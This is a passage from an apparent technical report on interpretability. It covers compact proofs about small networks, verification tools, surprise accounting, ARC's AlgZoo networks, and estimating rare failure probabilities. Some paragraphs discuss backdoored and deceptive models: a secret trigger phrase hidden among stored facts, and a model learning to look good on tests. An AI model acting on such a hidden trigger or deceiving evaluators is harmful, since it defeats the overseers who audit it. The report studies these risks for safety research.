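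They then trained more models, bringing the total to 151. In 100 of these, every neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, as the explanation requires. The rectangle account was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 models. The median guaranteed error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to judge between explanations. Their networks were given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and had to find the result of carrying out one after the other. Two earlier teams had explained similar networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had overlooked, and built an idealised network from it. For each pair of inputs, their program calculates the least by which the right answer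 could lead the others in the idealised network, and the most by which the real network could differ from the idealised one. It counts the pair as correct if the lead is too large for that difference to overturn.

This ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. When Wu and colleagues used only the earlier explanations, they could not get a useful guarantee faster than by checking every pair. The speedup is small, but the experiment gave a reason to prefer one explanation over others that had seemed plausible. The low bounds for some networks are harder to interpret, because they can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the error estimates are too loose.

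### Verification without an explanation

Computer scientists already had tools for proving things about neural networks without an explanation of what the network has learned. These tools usually check whether small changes to one input can change the network's answer. For example, a tool may have to prove that the network answers "7" for every image within a set distance of a certain picture of a 7.

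The one-neuron network from the beginning of this report illustrates the method. Suppose f₁ and f₂ can take any value from 0 to 1, and we want to show that the two outputs never add up to more than 1. Since h = f₁ − f₂ lies between −1 and 1, each output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. That bound is too loose, so we split the problem into cases. If h is positive, the dog output is zero and the sum is at most 1. If h is negative, the French output is zero and the sum is again at most 1. Modern tools do the same on a large scale, passing ranges of values through the network and splitting the problem into cases when the ranges are too loose. Each ReLU can double the number of cases.

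Researchers compare these tools at a yearly competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that verification remains an open problem "despite significant efforts". They add that many tools reason about exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers as they run a network, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the software.

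These tools can handle fairly large networks. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the tool α,β-CROWN resolved each of eleven queries about the image classifier VGG16, which has about 138 million weights, in under three minutes. VGG16 is far larger than the Max-of-K transformers but far smaller than leading language models. But each result covers only one small region of inputs. Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee about all inputs, and the tools' method of splitting cases takes too much computation for that.

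### Circuits that provably match the model

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses these tools to test circuits. Most circuit studies compare the circuit with the full model on a sample of inputs, so the two may differ on other inputs. Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a single input, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a small region around the sampled ones. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, as long as the tool can still prove the match.

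They compared this with the same search based on sampling, using four standard image datasets. Circuits found by sampling held up across the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proven circuits held up in every case, as the proofs guarantee. They were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Finding each proven circuit on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling. Hadad and colleagues got similar results when they varied the values that replace the ablated components. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation matched the model across the whole range of replacement values in 33% to 63% of cases.

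They also show that a circuit can look minimal when it isn't. Suppose a network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components are 1. One component carries the property that matters, and two others carry identical copies of something irrelevant, which cancel out. Removing any single component changes the output, so a test that removes them one at a time would count all three as necessary. But removing both copies together leaves the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this mistake if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, and they give conditions on the proven regions that ensure it never does.

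These guarantees address some of the complaints about circuit scores that depend on the choice of ablation, but they are narrow. A proven circuit is only guaranteed to give the same output as the model near certain images. That output may be wrong, and the proof doesn't require anyone to know what the circuit's components represent. Finding the circuit also doesn't reduce the computation needed, because the tool has to analyse the full network together with the circuit. The method is therefore limited to what ordinary verification can handle, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is limited for the most advanced models.

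### From four numbers to a language model

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible ten-token inputs. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe to finish. Gross told Filan that checking every input takes a minute or so for Max-of-4, but for Max-of-20 it would take about as much computation as training GPT-4.

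An explanation could in principle reduce the number of cases from 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁵, if it let the proof check only combinations of three tokens. But considering only small combinations worked for Max-of-K because the answer depends on one token, and the right continuation of a sentence often depends on many tokens at once.

When Filan interviewed him, Gross was working on a version for language models. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers the activations of all layers together. The program would first compute what the model's loss would be if the crosscoder's features were a perfect description. It would then bound how far they are from perfect, including how much each pair of features interacts. The computation required grows with the square of the number of features instead of with the number of texts. A dictionary of 30 million features, the size Anthropic used for Claude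 3.5 Haiku, would still require about 10¹⁵ runs of the model.

Gross did not expect this to produce a real guarantee, because he thought the bounds would almost certainly be useless unless there were nearly as many features as texts. He hoped instead to use the unfinished proof to find the feature interactions that contribute most to the error, and then study those.

### Whether proof asks too much

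ARC funded the original project but concluded that proofs about large networks are not a workable long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that "the notion of proof is too strict". A proof must bound the worst case for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question.

This reflects a general difficulty in mathematics, where it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that one-tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect any other share. Researchers face the same difficulty when they study a circuit in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds another. To prove anything about the second neuron, they would have to rule out a third that cancels the effect of the first. In practice, they assume no such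 neuron exists unless someone finds one.

ARC wants to make that kind of assumption systematic. Its algorithms would estimate a network's behaviour from the structure people have found, treat the rest as random, and revise the estimate if more structure turns up. ARC scores both the length and the accuracy of such explanations in bits, which puts them on one scale. For the Max-of-K model, ARC produced an estimate that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Unlike a valid lower bound, however, an estimate can be too optimistic. If a network contains a mechanism that nobody has found, treating it as random could give exactly the wrong answer.

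Gross agrees that noise is the main problem but told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. One of his ideas is to change the network. Further training could shrink leftover values that do nothing until even their worst-case effect is harmless. Some leftovers can't be removed because they do useful work elsewhere in the network. For those, he suggests replacing arrangements that happen to work with ones designed to work. For example, random directions in a space of many dimensions hardly overlap, but confirming this means checking every pair. Directions chosen by a rule can come with a known limit on their overlap.

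His other argument is about automation. Language models can already write labels for another model's neurons, but it is hard to tell how far to trust the labels. An automated system that has to produce a proof can't succeed by cheating, because anyone can check whether the proof is valid, how long it is and how tight a bound it gives. Only the time needed to check a proof counts towards its length, so an AI system could use any amount of computation to search for one. This would partly address Olah's worry that people who use one AI system to audit another have to trust the auditor. They would need to trust only the proof checker and the formal statement of what it had checked. That statement would be very hard to write for a property like "does no harm", though it is easy for "outputs the largest number".

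The evidence so far seems to support ARC's doubts about large networks. The guarantee for one of the simplest transformers fell from 95% to about 30% as the proofs got shorter, and in the modular-addition model the proven error was more than ten times the real one. Gross's case for proof is stronger when proof is used to grade explanations, and he says his project moved in that direction because proofs were so hard to get. His plan to alter networks until they are provable is also reasonable, but someone would have to show that it works on a model people want to use.

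The two positions overlap. Gross suggested to Filan that researchers could prove what they can about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or estimates like ARC's for the rest. He had not yet tested how tight the resulting bounds would be.

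## Counting an explanation's length in bits

A compact proof has two scores, its length and the accuracy it guarantees, with no set way to trade one off against the other. If one proof is half as long as another but guarantees 70% accuracy instead of 95%, it isn't clear which is the better explanation. Measuring both scores in bits puts them on the same scale. This approach is based on the idea that people who understand something can describe it briefly.

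A one-line program can print a file that repeats "01" a million times, but a program that prints the results of two million coin tosses almost always has to be about as long as the list of results. So anyone who finds a much shorter description of a file has found a pattern in it, and the number of bits they save measures how much pattern they found.

Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, gives a rule for choosing between hypotheses. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total when you add the bits needed to state it to the bits needed to state the data to someone who already knows it. Suppose 1,000 tosses of a coin give 900 heads. Listing them one by one takes 1,000 bits. Stating an event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so for someone who knows that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, each head takes about 0.15 bits and each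 tail about 3.3, or 469 bits in all. Stating the 90% accurately enough takes about 5 more, which brings the total to 474. If the tails fall on every tenth toss, a sentence stating that pattern can replace the whole list.

A hypothesis that lists the results of all 1,000 coin tosses describes the data completely, but stating it takes 1,000 bits, as many as recording the tosses directly. Causal scrubbing doesn't count the length of a hypothesis, so a table of the model's outputs can pass it.

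### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

In 2024 ARC proposed a version of this for neural networks, called surprise accounting. The thing to explain is a surprising fact about a network, such as its high accuracy:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, or how often something in it happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. ARC compares the first term to a proof's length and the second to the tightness of its bound. It also notes that the total is very similar to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises a statistical model for each parameter it fits.

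ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. One half of the circuit combines the eight inputs through seven gates into a single value. The other half does the same with another seven gates, and a last gate combines the two values. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
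|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, the AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so each takes one bit to specify. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. Because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, each output then takes log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

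The next pattern concerns 15 pairs of matching positions in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, both positions have one or neither does. As a result, the two halves tend to disagree. If the AND and OR gates are still assumed to be random, the disagreement weakens by half at each layer, and by the last gate the correlation between the halves is −0.125. The chance that both halves are FALSE falls from 25% to 21.9%. Including this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation and saves slightly more than 15 bits.

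Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so swapping the gates and negating the inputs makes the second half output the opposite of the first, and one of them is always TRUE. Describing the swap adds seven bits to the explanation, one for each pair of gates, and leaves no surprise.

ARC could tell that it could stop looking for a better explanation because it had built the circuit. It chose the first half at random, made the second half the negation of the first, and joined the two with an OR gate. That fixed the same 23 choices that the explanation lists. When an explanation's surprise matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

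In the third row of the table, the NOT pattern alone improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, though it is most of the way to the right answer. This suggests a practical difficulty for ARC, which hopes to find explanations automatically by writing one with free parameters and using gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, to minimise total surprise while the network itself trains. A search that follows immediate improvements could easily miss a pattern that helps only in combination with another.

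Surprise accounting sensibly accepts a lookup table as an explanation in some cases. A table of facts is good enough when the network has memorised unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise. But if the network has learned a rule, an explanation that uses the rule will be shorter than the table.

### Full understanding as a number of bits

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks published in January 2026 as a challenge to other researchers, uses this comparison to define full understanding. By its definition, someone fully understands a network if they can deduce its accuracy from its structure with total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks takes 10 bits of optimisation, because ten yes-or-no choices single out one of 1,024 options.

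The threshold makes sense because selection makes a trained network better than a random one. If an explanation leaves more surprise than selection accounts for, part of the network's success still looks like a coincidence. But the definition concerns average accuracy or loss, so someone could meet it without being able to list the inputs the network gets wrong.

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family that reads a list of numbers one at a time and has to give the position of the second-largest. The network updates a few neurons after each number, then computes a score for every position after the last number.

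The smallest network has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller. After analyzing it, ARC built a version by hand that is always right. In this version, one neuron ends up holding the second number minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second, with any negative result replaced by zero. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

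The trained network does nearly the same. Its decision depends on the first number times one coefficient minus the second number times another, and the coefficients differ across six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the network is right as long as a particular one of the two coefficients is larger. In the other two, which contain the cases where the numbers are nearly equal, the coefficients need to match, and they do to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

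ARC counted 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and whether each of four was larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude. It counted another 4 bits for the four regions where one coefficient has to be larger, and 22 bits for the two near-matches (11 each). The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC thinks this total plausibly equals the bits of optimisation, and is fairly comfortable calling the explanation full understanding.

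That explanation checks the regions one by one, which works only because there are six. The number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper, so the same method would soon need far more bits than the network's weights contain. The next network, which has 32 parameters and reads three numbers, is too deep for this method. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to combine checks, and believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though less confidently than the first. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

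### The network with 432 parameters

The third network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC made real progress on it. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds that sum. On the numbers 2, 5 and 3 they would do this:

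| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar gaps, but each leaves out one recent number. These gaps are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to design a network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time.

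ARC decoded five neurons in terms anyone can follow and could build a better network than the one it was studying. But it says it doesn't fully understand the trained network, because it could not use what it knew to estimate the 95.3% adequately. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. Its descriptions of the five are approximations, and it had not worked out how large their errors were. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to reach even an easier goal, an estimate as accurate as random sampling using the same amount of computation.

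This seems to me the most instructive result

 in AlgZoo, because most interpretability research would count five decoded neurons and an improved design as success.

Readers attempted the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula for four of the neurons, including three that ARC had described. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. It accounts for 99.2% of the variance in those neurons' activations (about 95% in some subsets). The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behavior, and had not looked at ten of the neurons.

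Another reader, Martin Keane, found that almost every ablation greatly reduced the network's accuracy, so the network uses all its neurons. He also found that the network becomes 100% accurate if every input except the two largest is set to zero. He then worked out which neurons are active at each step in this simplified case. Given those, the rest of the calculation is linear, and a separate matrix describes it for each pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy.

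Another participant asked Keane to turn his argument into an estimate of the accuracy, deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane thought he was getting close but wasn't sure he had followed the brief. His formula can't explain why the real accuracy is 95.3%, because it includes only the two largest numbers. The network makes no mistakes when the other eight are zero, so the errors must come from those eight.

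ARC does not appear to have published a solution since. Its main advance has been on wide networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that beats sampling on these networks, and ARC has opened a public contest to improve on it. These networks lack the learned structure that makes the 432-parameter network hard.

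### Counting the bits of optimisation

ARC's definition depends on how precisely training selected the network, which nobody knows how to measure exactly. The size of the weights gives an upper limit, since training can't select a network more precisely than its weights specify it. If each of the ten parameters in the smallest network takes 32 bits, the limit is 320 bits, eight times ARC's count of 40. ARC thinks 40 is about right because training probably had to make the coefficients match. That is plausible, but it isn't an independent check, because the explanation lists the same near-matches.

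In principle, one could measure what share of random networks perform as well as the trained one. If the share is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, selecting such a network takes 40 bits. Someone with enough computing power could perhaps estimate this share for a network with ten parameters. For 432 parameters, even one bit per parameter would mean a share of one in 2⁴³², far too small to estimate by drawing networks at random. The share also depends on how the random weights are drawn, since drawing them from a range centred on good values makes good networks more common.

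Equivalent networks also complicate the count. Swapping the two neurons of the smallest network, along with their connections, doesn't change its behavior. The number of acceptable networks is therefore twice what a list of exact signs suggests, which lowers the surprise by one bit. A network with 16 neurons has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings, which lowers the surprise by 44 bits.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, gives an example of a network with a very short description that is almost no help in understanding it. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with no outside training data. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce all of its weights. AlphaZero therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest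 program that produces a given output. But learning about the network from this program would still require repeating the training and then studying the result.

A useful explanation therefore has to be quick to use as well as short. The account suggests a series of programs for the same network, each longer than the last but faster to run. Its author calls much of this thinking half-baked and admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example.

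A short description may also be unreadable. Any pattern left in a description could be used to shorten it further, so the shortest one looks like noise, as a compressed file does. Shortening an explanation makes it clearer up to a point, but shortening it further makes it harder to understand.

### The price of a larger dictionary

Researchers can also score a sparse autoencoder by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to send a colleague, say, a billion activations using it. The message has to include the dictionary and, for each activation, the list of active features, their strengths, and a correction for the reconstruction error.

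As an invented example, suppose each activation consists of 1,000 numbers at 8 bits each, or 8,000 bits. A dictionary of about a million features, stored at the same precision and spread over a billion activations, adds 8 bits per activation. Naming 32 active features out of a million takes about 522 bits, and their strengths take 256 more, so the total is about 787 bits before correcting the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, each of the 1,000 numbers in the correction takes roughly 1.7 fewer bits than the original. That saves about 1,660 bits, so the autoencoder shortens the description by about 870 bits per activation overall.

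With 16 times as many features, the dictionary takes 134 bits per activation and naming 32 of them takes 650, which brings the total to about 1,040. The larger dictionary is the better explanation only if it saves another 254 bits on the correction, which requires cutting the unexplained variance from 10% to about 7%. Loss recovered gives no such threshold because it has no penalty for extra features.

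Counting bits also shows why a dictionary with one entry for every data point doesn't help. Naming one entry in a billion takes only 30 bits, but the dictionary has to contain every activation in full, at 8,000 bits each. The total is 8,030 bits per activation, slightly more than sending the activations without a dictionary.

The result depends on the code as well as the dictionary. If every feature takes the same number of bits to name, then naming both "animal" and "dog" takes twice as many bits as naming "dog" alone, and the score favours the absorption described earlier, in which the animal feature stops responding to dogs. A better code would use the fact that every dog is an animal and add no bits for "animal" once "dog" is named. Someone therefore has to decide which relationships between features the code may use, and how precisely the correction has to restore the original. A looser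 tolerance shortens the correction and favours smaller dictionaries.

### How short could an explanation of a language model be?

Language models store many facts, and a fact that doesn't follow from anything else can't be compressed away. If researchers knew how many such facts a model stores, they could set a lower bound on the length of any complete explanation of it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and pronoun, which comes to 47.6 bits per person. They wrote these facts up as short biographies and used them to train models with between a million and half a billion parameters. They counted the bits a model had learned by measuring how well it predicted the facts, ignoring the connecting words.

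After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs roughly 260 million parameters to learn the facts about ten million people, which take up about 516 million bits, including the people's names. Rounding the trained model's weights to 8 bits made almost no difference to how much it stored.

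At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters would hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. As plain text, that is half a million books of 500,000 characters each. The argument that no explanation can be shorter is that there are only 2ᴮ different messages of B bits, so B bits of weights or of explanation can't distinguish between more than 2ᴮ possible sets of facts.

The number of bits a model memorizes per parameter varies a good deal with the experiment. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. They measured how many fewer bits are needed to encode the data when the model is available. This saving stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they added. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels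 and a different family of transformers, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | A trillion parameters would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 450 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 250 GB |
| Facts seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 125 GB |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 98 GB |
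| Facts seen 100 times among seven times as much junk (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.05 | 6 GB |

These estimates all extrapolate from small models to one at least 2,000 times as large as any that Allen-Zhu and Li trained. They also describe the model's capacity, but the minimum length of an explanation depends on what the model actually contains. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is under 2 gigabytes. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. The 250 gigabytes is therefore a minimum for a model full of unrelated facts, and real models may well hold less.

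A model that learns few useful facts from data full of junk, as in the last row of the table, may still need a long explanation. It may have used the rest of its capacity to memorise junk, which a complete explanation has to include too.

An explanation could also be shorter if it referred to other sources. "The model stores every birth date in Wikidata" is a short sentence, but only someone with a copy of Wikidata can use it, and the explanation would still have to list every date the model gets wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof requires the facts to be random for a similar reason, since someone could build one fixed set of facts into the design of a network.

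None of this counts against ARC's definition. Training had to select the weights that store the facts, so those bits count as optimisation, and the definition allows the explanation to be just as long. A 250-gigabyte explanation could therefore meet the definition, even though it would be too long for anyone to read.

### Listing the facts and explaining the machinery

One reply is that nobody needs to understand a list of birthdays, so researchers could explain how the model stores and uses facts and attach the facts as an appendix. The part that would need explaining corresponds to what computer scientists call sophistication, which measures only the structured part of a description. A random string has very high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication, because "it's random" describes everything important about it. A string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program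 that specifies a set containing the string, where the set captures all the string's structure and the bits needed to pick the string out of the set look random.

The invented biographies divide clearly into a structured part and a random part. The structured part consists of the lists of possible names, cities and employers, the sentence templates and the rule for combining them. The random part is 516 million bits for ten million people. If a model trained on the biographies divided as clearly, most of the explanation's length would be in the appendix, and the part that needed explaining might be quite short.

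Real models may not divide so neatly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store as many facts without MLP layers as with them, provided each fact appears 1,000 times in training, so attention layers can evidently hold facts too. The researchers infer that facts are stored compactly across all the layers, which means we probably can't set one part of the network aside as the appendix.

Where to draw the line is also partly a matter of choice. Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from general learning by using a reference model, usually a larger one trained on more data. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the model under study needs 60, they count the difference, 40 bits, as memorised. If a better reference model needs only 70 bits, they count only 10 bits as memorised by the same model. The exact version of sophistication would not depend on a reference model,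 but nobody can compute it, because that would mean searching through all possible programs with no limit on how long they run. Versions with a time limit are computable.

Morris and colleagues offer some evidence that large models contain more than a list of facts. Once a model's capacity is full, more training text makes it memorise less of each passage and learn more of the general patterns. In their example, a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the text. But the general patterns might number in the millions, each useful in a few situations. Rules of thumb for playing Go or fixing a certain kind of bug are structure rather than random facts, so an explanation of the machinery would have to cover all of them.

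For safety, the more serious problem is that the appendix could contain a dangerous detail. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave when it reads a secret phrase of four tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The phrase takes about 66 bits to specify, or one part in 30 billion of a 2-trillion-bit list, and looks as random as everything around it. An explanation could correctly describe how the model looks things up and include the phrase in its list without alerting a reader to the danger.

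The account of ARC's research gives a related reason for keeping the facts. A plan might be harmful because of something the model knows and people don't, for example that a chemical that improves refrigerators also destroys the ozone layer. An overseer who doesn't know this can't see the harm. ARC therefore wants to record each fact as the model learns it and supply it to the algorithm that estimates the risk of catastrophe. Its researchers expect this to work only during training, because results in cryptography suggest that extracting all the facts from a finished model could be impossible.

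## Estimating rare failures from a network's structure

Because the algorithm that would receive these facts only has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, ARC can judge an explanation by what it predicts. An explanation is good enough if an algorithm can use it to estimate the model's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. (If a catastrophic output counts as 1 and any other output as 0, the average is the probability of a catastrophe.)

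A million random runs will almost certainly not produce an event whose probability is one in ten billion, or one whose probability is one in 10²⁰, so we can't distinguish the two probabilities from the runs. ARC wants estimates that work in this range because it hopes to use them in training. One process would search for kinds of input on which the model is likely to fail, while another would adjust the model to lower the estimated probability of failure.

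### Deducing an average instead of observing it

ARC requires these estimates to be mechanistic, though it admits it has no formal definition of the term. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from how the network works, without assuming that unobserved runs resemble observed ones.

Suppose a network takes 30 yes-or-no inputs, which allows about a billion combinations, and a simple analysis of its structure gives an estimated average output of 0. The network then outputs 1 on each of 100 randomly chosen combinations. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate 100 divided by a billion, because it changes its estimate to 1 for the 100 tested combinations but keeps it at 0 for the rest, since nothing found so far in the structure connects them. If the network in fact always outputs 1, the sampler is right, and the mechanistic estimate stays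 badly wrong until someone supplies a structural explanation for the constant output.

It makes sense to ignore even such strong evidence when a model may have learned to look good on tests. One of ARC's researchers extends the rule to a model's parts. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator must not treat them as correlated in general. He adds that studying each neuron separately would not be enough, because deception would lie in how the neurons interact.

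### Three one-in-a-million conditions

To show how structure can help, ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that probability by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows how the detector works can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about 3 × 10⁶ runs.

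The method needs so few runs only because it assumes the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Three million runs would probably reveal that mistake, because they would contain about three catastrophes. A weaker correlation is harder to detect. If the other two conditions hold in one of every thousand cases where the first does, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁹. That is a billion times higher than the estimate, but three million runs have only a 0.3% chance of containing a catastrophe.

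The case for independence therefore has to come from the model's structure. ARC gives the example of a circuit that checks whether x₁ and x₂ are both true, and whether x₂ and x₃ are both true. Each check succeeds a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a 1/16 chance that both succeed. The correct probability is 1/8 because both checks use x₂, and an explanation would need to include this fact. A proof could not wrongly treat the checks as independent, since it would have to establish independence first.

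### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC turned its hope into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It says that for any network design M there is an estimator G, and for any weights θ there is an explanation π, at most about as long as the weights, that together do as well as sampling. For every tolerance ε, G has to be mechanistic and stay within the limits on time and error mentioned earlier:

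running time of G is of order Time(M)/ε²

squared error of G ≤ ε² × variance of M's output

Time(M) is the time one run of the network takes. The limits on G's time and error both come from sampling. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.01, a sampler needs 10,000 runs for a typical error of 0.01, so G may take as long as those 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as the sampler.

Stated like this, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into a question c and a remainder x. Someone fixes the explanation first and then draws the question at random. The accuracy condition becomes

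E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for the explanation to list the answers. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over the questions, because a few of them could encode programs that no explanation written in advance would help with. This leaves a gap for safety, though, since the question of how often a model causes a catastrophe is one that people chose, not one drawn at random.

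ARC believes the principle because it thinks a network's average can't differ from a sensible guess for no reason. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share inputs, and an explanation can include that fact. Another is that only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case the explanation only has to identify those inputs, and the estimator can check every combination itself.

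The conjecture is bold. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* points out that it implies an algorithm could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths of the programs' strategies, instead of having them play.

However, matching sampling is not enough for rare failures. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion and G may use as much time as a million runs, the principle allows a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is thirty times the probability, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. This expectation matters for safety, but it is not part of the principle.

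### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next token. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimator about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

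Two of the methods use importance sampling, which means they search for inputs that produce the token and then correct for having searched. For example, if inputs of a certain kind make up one in a million of the original distribution but one in ten of the inputs the search tries, each success with an input of that kind counts as only 1/100,000 of a success. The simpler method treats each position in the text separately, while the other accounts for combinations of tokens.

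The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, so they don't need to find a single example. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The other records the last activation before the output on each of the 65,000 runs and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives over four billion artificial activations. Here are the average results for the largest model. The last two columns show a constant error that would produce each loss.

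| Method | Loss | Equivalent to estimates that are too low by | Or too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.62 | 5.3 times | 36 times |
| Bell curve | 2.48 | 5.1 times | 32 times |
| Recombined activations | 2.16 | 4.7 times | 23 times |
| Search, one position at a time | 1.92 | 4.4 times | 18 times |
| Search, with combinations | 1.48 | 3.8 times | 11 times |

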